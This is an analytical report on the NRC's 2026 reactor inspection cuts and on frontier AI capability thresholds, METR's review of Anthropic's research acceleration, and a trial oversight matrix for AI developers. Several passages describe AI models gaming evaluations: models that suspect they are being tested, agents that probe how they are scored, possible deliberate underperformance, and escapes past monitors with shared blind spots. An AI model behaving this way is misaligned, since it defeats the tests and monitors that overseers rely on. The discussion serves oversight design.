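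The fall in serious findings also reflects both better equipment and better work. King attributes much of it to plant modifications that made any given failure less dangerous. At the imaginary plant, a bad procedure disabled one generator for 30 days, which raised core damage frequency by 8 × 10⁻⁶ a year and made the finding White. If the licensee then bought a portable generator that works nine times in ten when the other two fail, the same mistake would add only 8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, and the finding would be Green because the plant was safer, even though its mechanics were no more careful.

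Commissioner Douglas Weaver makes a similar point in favour of the cuts in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, crediting part of the lower risk to FLEX, the portable pumps and generators that licensees added after the Fukushima accidents. If a mistake now matters less, the NRC can reasonably spend less effort looking for it. The argument is weaker for mistakes that could disable the old and new equipment at the same time, and someone has to check that the portable equipment works.

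A better measure of licensees' mistakes may be the number of Green findings that equipment failures or plant events revealed. How strictly inspectors interpret "more than minor" affects this number less than it affects the number of findings they discover themselves. King reports that the findings revealed by failures or events fell by 25% to 50% over 20 years, depending on the years compared. That is still an improvement, but much smaller than 70% or 86%.

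The inspections may also have caused some of the improvement. Crowell refers to the programme's "obvious efficacy", but the trends cannot prove it, because every plant received the baseline inspection, which left no comparison group. Better maintenance, pressure from INPO and the high cost of shutdowns could have produced the same results. King acknowledges that nobody can calculate exactly how many inspection hours a given level of performance requires.

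King compares 2,165 inspection hours per site in 2000 with 2,012 just before the cuts, and says that performance improved while inspection hours barely changed. Crowell calls this somewhat misleading, because the figure peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. Performance improved while the NRC was adding inspections, and kept improving after it cut about 400 hours. The later period supports King's view that a modest cut does no obvious harm, but the 2026 cut is much larger. A trial at some of the sites, with the others as a comparison group, would have been a better test than comparing fleet averages over time.

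King also relied on the findings from each kind of inspection. From 2015 to 2024 the NRC issued 84 findings greater than Green. About 65% came from equipment failures, plant events, special inspections after something had gone wrong, or resident inspectors' yearly follow-up of selected problems. The other 35% came from inspections of security, emergency preparedness and radiation safety. Engineering inspections apparently produced none, although they took about a quarter of the time spent on reactor safety.

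This supports cutting the engineering inspections, if their purpose is to find serious faults. But it does not support cutting the security and emergency preparedness inspections, which lost about half their hours even though NRC inspectors had found serious problems there. King justifies the emergency preparedness cuts by saying that inspectors had not found significant problems in the particular procedures he made less frequent.

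Marzano (2026), in *Commissioner Marzano’s Vote on SECY-26-0014*, disputes the test itself. Engineering inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of what they find should be of very low significance. Recent findings include poor testing and weak programmes for managing ageing equipment. If a licensee fixes such a problem early, the NRC records a Green finding, and nobody can tell whether the problem would otherwise have led to a Yellow one.

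### The votes and the staff's dissent

Crowell, Marzano and Weaver voted for most of the package, including the new screen. They and Commissioner David Wright wanted to keep the team inspection of problem-solving. The staff had proposed holding it only when a plant gave cause for concern.

King had defended that proposal with ten years of data. Work under the problem-solving procedure had produced 972 findings, more than any other procedure. Twelve were White, none of them from the team inspection. Crowell objected that this misrepresented the team's purpose, which is to judge whether the licensee's whole system works. Because licensees would now keep more problems in their own corrective action programs, out of the NRC's public reports, Crowell thought it even more important for inspectors from outside the site to look at those records.

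Some of the staff agreed. The paper went to the Commission with a formal dissent about the screening change, but the NRC has not published the dissent. The signatory for Region III, the Midwest office, is marked "non-concur" on the paper's sign-off page. Crowell describes a staff view that the new screen and the loss of the team inspection would together leave the NRC unable to address problems before they became serious. The NRC had found the same weakness at Davis-Besse, where inspectors saw many of the symptoms but wrote no findings about them.

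On 25 March the Commission decided to keep the team inspection but hold it every three years, cut the team from four people to two, and limit the inspection to the corrective action program. The staff moved the inspection's other subjects, such as how licensees learn from events elsewhere, to optional yearly samples.

The Commission made a larger cut to engineering inspections. The staff had proposed one 175-hour inspection a year. Weaver wanted to use that schedule for two years before moving to one inspection every three years, and Crowell opposed any longer interval until the NRC had evaluated the yearly inspections. The Commission adopted the three-year interval immediately. According to Morgan Lewis, that decision followed the vote of the chairman, Ho Nieh, who thought other inspections could cover engineering work as needed.

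This weakened the staff's answer to the dissent. Their evaluation of the new screen had given four reasons why the NRC could still monitor safety culture after the combined cuts, and the first was a yearly engineering inspection. Marzano's vote relied on the same reasons. The Commission cut back the engineering inspection after restoring a different safeguard that the staff had wanted to remove.

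It also made the total reduction larger than 38%. Two NRC engineers, Obadina and Siwy, in *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes*, calculate that the team inspection adds back 35 hours a year while the engineering change removes about 117. If nothing else changed, that leaves

1,245 + 35 − 117 = 1,163

hours a year, or about 22 a week. This is 42% below the old baseline and less than half of the peak that Crowell cited. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, published after the vote, still gave the reduction as 38%.

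Crowell's broadest objection was about the agency's priorities. After Three Mile Island, investigators concluded that the NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and paid too little attention to those already running. In 2026 the agency was again preparing for a wave of new reactors, after what Crowell called "historically high attrition" among its staff. In its decision, the Commission told the staff to train regional inspectors for licensing work as the agency moves resources away from oversight. Crowell doubted that brief training could make inspection and licensing jobs interchangeable, or quickly produce a replacement for an experienced inspector when a plant got into trouble.

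The industry argues that operators have earned the reduction. King lists the industry's wish for less oversight and lower costs among the points in favour of the changes. Morgan Lewis, which advises licensees, notes that the plants' performance also depends on the operators and on INPO. Crowell agreed that INPO's work is valuable but thought it should complement independent oversight, not replace it. INPO's scores are unpublished, so they cannot replace the information that the public will lose from NRC reports.

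UCS had argued for closer inspection long before these votes, and its main example was Palo Verde. Supplemental inspections revealed the extent of that plant's problems, and the March vote did not reduce inspections of that kind. But a plant receives them only after the baseline inspection, an event or an indicator produces a result above Green. Under the January changes, several White results no longer lead to the more thorough inspection that comes with Column 3.

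King acknowledged many of the risks. He warned in his paper that without large team inspections the NRC may miss hidden faults, and that it may take longer to notice the early causes of a decline, but he concluded that the new programme would remain effective. He therefore disagreed with Crowell and Marzano mostly about how much of this risk to accept, and how soon the NRC would know if it had cut too far.

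### Carrying out the changes

The revised inspections began on 1 July 2026, according to the plan Benney recorded. On 1 September the NRC set the new team inspection at one week and deleted its old examples of minor problems (NRC, *Change Notice 26-038*, 2026).

The January decision lets the staff make most future changes by informing the commissioners instead of asking for a vote. The Commission let the staff withdraw a paper on security ratings because the matter no longer required its consent (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements Memorandum SECY-25-0087*). The staff can use this freedom to restore inspections quickly if safety declines, a possibility the March decision mentions, or to cut them further. Morgan Lewis points out that the NRC does not always publish the notes the staff will use to inform commissioners.

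The NRC has no firm rule for deciding whether it has cut inspection too much. Crowell wanted the staff to say by the end of 2026 how they would measure the effects, which indicators they would use and what results would indicate harm. The Commission left this out of its decision and asked instead for a review of the new engineering inspection after 24 months and a broader assessment of all the regulatory changes together. The staff's own review of the new programme is due in December 2028. An agenda for July 2026 in the NRC's *ROP Bi-Monthly* (2026) includes performance goals and indicators for oversight. The measures the staff suggested in 2025 were mainly about efficiency, such as the share of time inspectors spend on paperwork.

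A review in 2028 may come too early to show much. Marzano expected the first three-year cycle to end in December 2029, so if inspectors work through the sites at an even pace, about a third will not have had the new engineering inspection by the time of the review. Precursors are also too rare to show a moderate change quickly. There were 74 from 2015 to 2024, or 7.4 a year. If the cuts raised that rate by half, the NRC would expect about 22 in two years instead of 15, and the usual statistical test would have only a 55% chance of detecting the difference. The staff would learn more by comparing what the new team inspections find in licensees' records with the problems that used to become Green findings, as Crowell proposed.

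Counts of serious findings will be harder to compare with earlier years. In August, NRC's *Change Notice 26-035* (2026) revised the guide for workers' radiation safety. Previously, a substantial potential for overexposure, or a failure that compromised the licensee's ability to measure doses, could produce a finding above Green. Now either is only enough to show that a deficiency is more than minor. Any drop in White radiation findings after 2026 may be due to this change.

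The NRC is also rewriting the regulations that its inspectors enforce. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that supports advanced reactors, lists a proposed rule from July whose title includes "Safety Oversight". On 11 September the agency announced another broad proposal on reactor licensing and oversight, according to Newsroom America. The NRC sets out the Reactor Oversight Process in its inspection manual and an internal directive, so the staff can change it without a new regulation.

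The rules could still affect its results. Most performance deficiencies are failures to meet a requirement, so if the NRC repeals a requirement, there may be no deficiency to rate. The August radiation guide already leaves out failures to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), although the NRC does not expect to finish its new radiation protection rule until February 2027.

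## Thresholds that trigger scrutiny of frontier AI

The NRC sets the thresholds for the plants it oversees, while the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly set their own. Each company promises to add safeguards or publish an analysis when a model reaches a certain level of ability. In 2025, EU rules for these models began to apply, and California and New York enacted laws that made some of these promises legal requirements.

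The main company documents are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). The laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who measures | Outside check | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
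| Anthropic's policy | Any of four capability thresholds | Anthropic | Compulsory review of risk reports in some cases | Planned safeguards |
| OpenAI's framework | "High" or "Critical" ability in three fields | OpenAI | Optional | Safeguards before release (High) or during development (Critical) |
| Google DeepMind's framework | "Critical capability levels" | Google DeepMind | Optional | Tighter security and a safety review before release |
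| EU AI Act and code | More than 10²⁵ operations in training | Developer, which notifies the European Commission | Outside evaluators in most cases; the Commission can demand information and run its own tests | Risk assessment, model reports and incident reports |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need yearly revenue above $500 million | Developer | No compulsory audit | Published framework, risk summaries and incident reports |
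| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Developer | A new state office | Similar to California's, with faster incident reports |

### What the companies promise

Two of Anthropic's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher threshold if it could replace the few specialists able to develop a new weapon. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers the automation of research, which Anthropic for now assesses only in AI research.

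For each threshold, Anthropic lists the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do, and a stricter set that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. At the lower weapons threshold, for example, it promises to keep filters that block dangerous requests and controls against the theft of its models.

Under Anthropic's earlier, stricter policy, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It dropped this pledge in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic may be right, but without the pledge, crossing a threshold no longer automatically stops training.

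OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The 2025 version of its framework gives two alternative tests for Critical self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The lagging indicator is a new generation of models arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and OpenAI's leadership decides. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI added a requirement for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

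Google DeepMind tests for early warning signs so that it can act before a model reaches a critical level. These levels cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. For AI research, it also reviews safety before using a model widely inside the company, because a model can speed up research without being released.

At all three companies, the developer's own staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each risk report. The board and a group of outside trustees see the report afterwards, but they have to approve it only if the company's case depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models would create much of the risk anyway.

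### Laws that start from computing power

The laws cover developers based on how much computation they use in training. Computation is easy to count and hard to dispute, but it only roughly indicates what a model can do. Anthropic's policy illustrates this with a scenario in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, two years after a model was trained with 10²⁶ operations, a developer could match it with about 1.1 × 10²⁵, far below California's threshold.

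A developer that crosses the EU threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. It must then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. The code calls for them to define their own risk tiers in advance and send the Commission a report on each model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

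Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident.

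Neither state tells developers where to set their thresholds. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, but a company that sets a lenient threshold and honestly follows it has complied.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's research threshold has had the most public test so far. The company considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically because AI is doing the research. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress. It must also be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automation rather than more staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

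Progress in AI compounds, so doubling its rate does not mean doubling the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient, which together make

3 × 3 = 9

times the effective computation. At double the rate, one year brings two years' worth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times.

The baseline must be both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help, over at least three generations of models. This avoids counting a recovery from a slow period as an acceleration, but Anthropic has to estimate what would have happened without AI.

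Ruling out that a model had reached the threshold had been getting harder for some time. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that doing so for its newest model took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its risk report that month relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably.

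Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. The public version put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

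METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In Anthropic's example, that would mean about 76 times the effective computation in a year instead of 81, a difference much too small to measure. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

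### What METR measured

METR also made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying internal data and interviewing Anthropic employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

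Much of the evidence they could publish came from an index that combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks.

| Analysis | Speed of progress since October 2025, relative to before |
| --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

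The threshold of two lies well inside both ranges, so the index alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR suggested that the lower figure in the last row may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that, judging from public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Including unreleased internal models makes a lasting change in the trend more plausible. An outside observer who waited for releases would therefore have noticed the acceleration later than Anthropic could.

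METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration in October to AI, though it called this judgement very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much AI had contributed.

Readers cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to verify but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster. If so, full publication would add to the risk under study. A government body could check the unredacted data without adding to that risk.

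METR's earlier reviews in 2026 gave Anthropic more control over the text but involved less internal evidence. In September, METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's analysis of sabotage risk.

| Review | Main evidence | Anthropic's power over the text |
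| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5.1, September | Anthropic's answers and its scores on 212 benchmarks, plus a few tests by METR over ten working days | Could review and edit; METR approved the final version |
| Sabotage risk, October | The company's internal risk report | Could redact or veto; made no redactions |
| Research acceleration, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Could redact non-public information; removed most of the key evidence |

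### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US securities regulator show how its position changed. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on the models it expected to build and the overall pace of its work, not on the observed abilities of its current models.

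A day earlier, the company had said in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was unsure. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read METR's assessment and the policy and thought the threshold had already been crossed.

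Letting a forecast trigger the threshold makes sense, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time that progress appears in benchmark scores. But forecasts are hard for outsiders to examine. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted forecasts for future models, along with other material, from METR's assessment.

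Meeting this threshold has modest immediate consequences. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' tendencies, and comprehensive logs of its AI development, which other AI systems will search for suspicious behaviour. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety projects. Anthropic describes these goals as "not hard commitments". It had finished one of them before announcing that it had met the threshold. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, after comparing the system with the work of outside hackers who had earned rewards for the same task.

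It is also unclear whether the announcement makes outside review compulsory. Anthropic promises a full review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. But the company has declared the threshold met without naming a model that crosses it. Read literally, the rule might not apply until Anthropic decides that a particular model has crossed the threshold. The trustees can request a review in the meantime. Anthropic's promise to delay development if it has a clear lead over competitors depends on the same definition. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

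### How well the measurements hold up

All these rules depend on tests that may become less informative as models improve. A benchmark stops distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top, and its questions can leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs for models to fix, was once among the most widely cited tests of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI said that it had lost its value (Epoch AI, 2026, *SWE-bench Verified*). Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Seeing the problems in training makes models look more capable than they are, while having correct solutions rejected makes them look less capable, so the errors do not always err on the side of caution.

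Evaluators can write harder tests, but these take time to build and check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. METR's estimate for Anthropic applies to tasks with a clear specification and a gradable result. Choosing which experiment to run next is a different kind of work, and benchmarks reveal less about it.

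Staff estimates cannot reliably show how much AI speeds up AI development. Brinsa reports that in informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate were accurate, models would not improve 12 times faster, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to finish it.

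A model may also suspect that its behavior is being tested, which is a problem for such tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one set of tests. Anthropic's August report lists such awareness as a limitation of its risk assessment.

Good test results are weaker evidence when a model suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use. If evaluators run 1,000 tests and see no misbehaviour, they can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves less than about 0.3% of the time, provided it behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If the model voiced suspicion in all but 40 of the tests, and only those 40 are informative, the limit rises to about 7%. Even those 40 may not be informative, since a model might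 suspect a test without mentioning it.

Models may also focus on the scoring rather than the task. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had apparently been trying mainly to learn how it was scored. This makes a high score harder to interpret. A low score is not fully reassuring either, because a capability threshold works only if the model shows what it can do, and a model that can find out how it is graded could in principle choose to do badly.

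## Applying graded reactor oversight to AI developers

When an AI model crosses a threshold set by its developer, the developer still largely decides what to do next. Several writers and legislators want to change this by borrowing from nuclear regulation, usually by putting inspectors inside the companies or grading models by how dangerous they are. No published proposal appears to adapt the Reactor Oversight Process itself, with its quarterly indicators, colour ratings and table of responses.

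### Proposals and objections

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys research on the NRC as a possible model for an AI regulator. One proposal it covers, affirmative safety, would require developers to show that their activities keep certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Chen (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for frontier releases.

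*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to graded oversight. Under this plan, federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, each with required safeguards, much as the Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories. Federal examiners, modelled on those at nuclear plants and large banks, would work inside the leading companies and test whether the safeguards match the risk. The levels would reflect how dangerous a model is, whereas the NRC's colours reflect how well a licensee performs. A regulator would need both grades, because a developer could handle a very dangerous model carefully or a less dangerous one badly.

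In *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, Bennett prefers banking as a model. The US Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest bank holding companies in 2014. Bank supervisors can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and decide what to examine next. Bennett thinks it matters little whether they work on site, since they can do most of the work remotely. Their discretion matters more, because a company can learn to satisfy a predictable reporting requirement while ignoring its purpose.

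Anthropic's chief executive cited the same precedent in September 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR evaluators had begun work there by mid-October and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

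*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive, would set no binding federal safety standards. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release. It would also let the Commerce Secretary stop a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, based on judgement rather than a published table.

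Outside groups already score AI developers, but a bad score doesn't require any action. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and three companies got an F. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published safety policies of twelve developers on 65 criteria each. Both resemble the NRC's old SALP grades more than its performance indicators, because they rely on experts' judgment of the evidence. Reviewers for an earlier index, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), complained that companies lacked measurable thresholds and clearly defined triggers for action, both of which the NRC's process has for reactors.

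Critics object to the cost and vagueness of such plans. Developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, so every week of delay is expensive. The research organisation RAND studied seven American security regimes, including the nuclear one, and warns that overly strict rules could limit innovation and keep out small firms. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, would rather apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. Lorica finds it more practical to require developers to evaluate internal models before using them to build new ones, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model was safe enough.

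### A trial matrix

The matrix below illustrates how a regulator might answer Lorica. Nobody has proposed it, and the thresholds are invented. It covers agents that a developer uses for its own work. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks, such as writing code or running experiments. Monitors are programs, often AI models themselves, that check what the agents do. A serious incident might be an agent breaking out of its test environment.

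| Indicator | White | Yellow | Who checks it | Response to White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious incidents in the last four quarters | 2 or more | 4 or more | Examiners compare the developer's reports with its security logs | Examiners review the developer's account of the causes within 30 days |
| Serious safety problems past their deadline | Any unfixed after 30 days | Any unfixed after 90 days | Examiners search messages and test records for problems that nobody entered | The developer may not put the affected system to new uses |
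| Share of agents' working hours that monitors cover | Below 99% | Below 95% | Examiners compare monitoring logs with computing records | The developer stops the unmonitored work or brings it under monitoring within seven days |
| Share of planted test cases that monitors catch | Below 90% | Below 80% | Examiners plant 50 cases a quarter without warning | Staff read a fixed sample of logs by hand until the monitors pass a retest |

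If any indicator were Yellow, the regulator's own team would investigate. The developer could not start using a more capable model internally until the team finished.

The next table compares the four indicators with the six properties that the NRC's task group looked for in 1999.

| Property | Serious incidents | Overdue fixes | Monitoring coverage | Planted tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
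| Objective measurement | Partly, since someone must judge what is serious | Yes, if the regulator defines the deadline | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold informed by risk | No | No | No | No |
| Reasonable sample | Poor, because incidents are rare | Known problems only | Good | Only misbehaviour that examiners thought of |
| Valid and verifiable | Partly | Partly | Easy to verify, but a weak sign of safety | Yes, if the monitors cannot recognise a test |
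| Encourages appropriate action | Could discourage looking for incidents | Could discourage recording problems | Mostly | Mostly, though developers may tune monitors to the tests |
| Time to correct | Little, if the first incident is severe | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The incident count would be the easiest indicator to start. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. But the count depends on how thoroughly a company looks for incidents. Suppose one developer's monitors cover 60% of its agents' work and find three incidents, while another's cover everything and find four. If the unmonitored work is similar to the rest, the first developer has had about five incidents. Yet it would get a White rating, while the more careful developer would get a Yellow. Examiners would therefore have to read the count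 together with the coverage figure.

A regulator would also have to decide whether to track the number of incidents or their rate. The NRC divides scrams by operating hours. Reactor hours change little from year to year, but agent use can grow very quickly. If a developer has four incidents in 10 million agent-hours and then eight in 100 million, its count has doubled and its rate has fallen by 80%. The count seems the better choice here, because a severe incident does the same harm no matter how many agent-hours pass without one.

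Overdue fixes would probably give the earliest warning of a badly run organisation, as a weak corrective action program can at a plant. The NRC's task group dropped a similar indicator because of a problem that an AI regulator could avoid by defining "on time" before collecting any figures. The regulator would still face the problem that the 72-hour rule created for power changes. A developer could delay officially recognising a problem or rate it as less than serious, so examiners would need to see the messages in which staff first mentioned it.

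Coverage is simple to calculate, but the unmonitored hours may be the ones that matter. A developer with 10 million agent-hours a quarter could leave 100,000 of them unmonitored and stay Green at 99%. If those hours all belonged to one secret project, the coverage figure would be a poor measure of the danger. Examiners should therefore look first at whatever the developer has exempted from monitoring.

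The planted tests have a statistical advantage over the NRC's scram count because a regulator can plant as many test cases as it likes, but has to wait for scrams. With 50 cases a quarter, monitors that normally catch 95% of them have a 4% chance of scoring below 90% by bad luck. If their true rate falls to 80%, they have a 95% chance of turning White that quarter. By comparison, a reactor whose scram rate has doubled from one a year to two has only about a 14% chance of turning White in a year. However, sound monitors would still get at least one false White result in about one year out of seven.

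All four indicators fail the NRC's second test, which requires a threshold informed by risk. Nobody knows, for example, how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when coverage drops from 99% to 95%.

### What the reactor process depends on

The NRC drew many of its lines between Green and White so that about 95% of plants would be Green, which requires a fleet of comparable plants. It now oversees 95 reactors. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the frontier of AI, and Future of Life Institute graded nine worldwide. If those nine were a random sample from a larger industry, the chance that even one belonged to its worst 5% would be

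1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%

so the sample would usually contain no example of the performance that the line is meant to catch. A line based on common practice would also be lenient wherever common practice is poor. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, and a 95% line would treat that as normal.

The best substitute is to compare each developer with its own past. Davis-Besse's leak rate was well above the plant's earlier average while it was still far below the NRC's threshold. But a developer that started badly would get an easy baseline, so experts would also have to set a fixed minimum, as the NRC did for emergency drills. Having few companies does make close inspection practical. Putting 20 inspectors at each of six developers would take 120 people, fewer than the NRC's 150 or so resident inspectors.

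AI also has no equivalent of ΔCDF, the common scale the NRC uses to compare different kinds of problems. Bennett agrees that there is no consensus on how to measure a model's safety, but thinks this strengthens the case for flexible supervisors over fixed rules. Another response is that the NRC doesn't use ΔCDF for emergency preparedness, security or radiation protection, where it relies mostly on criteria chosen by experts.

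A regulator could also model small parts of the problem. For example, it could model a developer whose agents attempt something seriously harmful ten times a year and must get past two monitors, each of which misses 5% of attempts.

| Assumption | Calculation | Attempts that get past both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The monitors miss different things | 10 × 0.05 × 0.05 | 0.025 a year, or one in 40 years |
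| The second misses half of what the first misses | 10 × 0.05 × 0.5 | 0.25 a year, or one in 4 years |

Two monitors built from similar models could easily share blind spots, just as one bad procedure can disable two generators. Planted tests could measure how often both miss the same attempt. The number of real attempts and the harm they would cause are much harder to estimate, so a calculation like this can rank safeguards but cannot estimate total risk.

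The lack of operating history is easier to remedy. When the NRC set its thresholds, it had years of scram and equipment records from every plant. California has required developers to report critical incidents only since January 2026. The SAFE AI Act would add a federal reporting requirement, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). A regulator could collect the trial indicators for a year before attaching any consequences to them, and could also learn which definitions cause confusion. Nuclear risk analysts also had to work from small failures, and agents' logs should contain plenty of those, but nobody has yet shown which small failures in AI lead to large ones.

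A worse problem is that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* If a developer replaced its main internal model every four months, the NRC's equipment index, which covers 12 quarters, would average nine generations of models. A finding that took the NRC's target of 255 days would arrive two generations late. Even the SAFE AI Act would not apply most of its measures for 18 months, as Hashim and colleagues point out, although its emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

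Measuring the company instead of the model would help. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues for regulating the risks from all of a developer's activities, including matters unrelated to any model's properties, such as watching for insiders who might sabotage safety systems. A company that fixes problems late will probably keep doing so when it changes models, so overdue fixes and coverage should stay meaningful longer than a benchmark score. The regulator could also act before it settles on a colour, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. It could shorten the reporting period to a month, but a shorter period contains fewer incidents, so chance would inevitably affect the results more.

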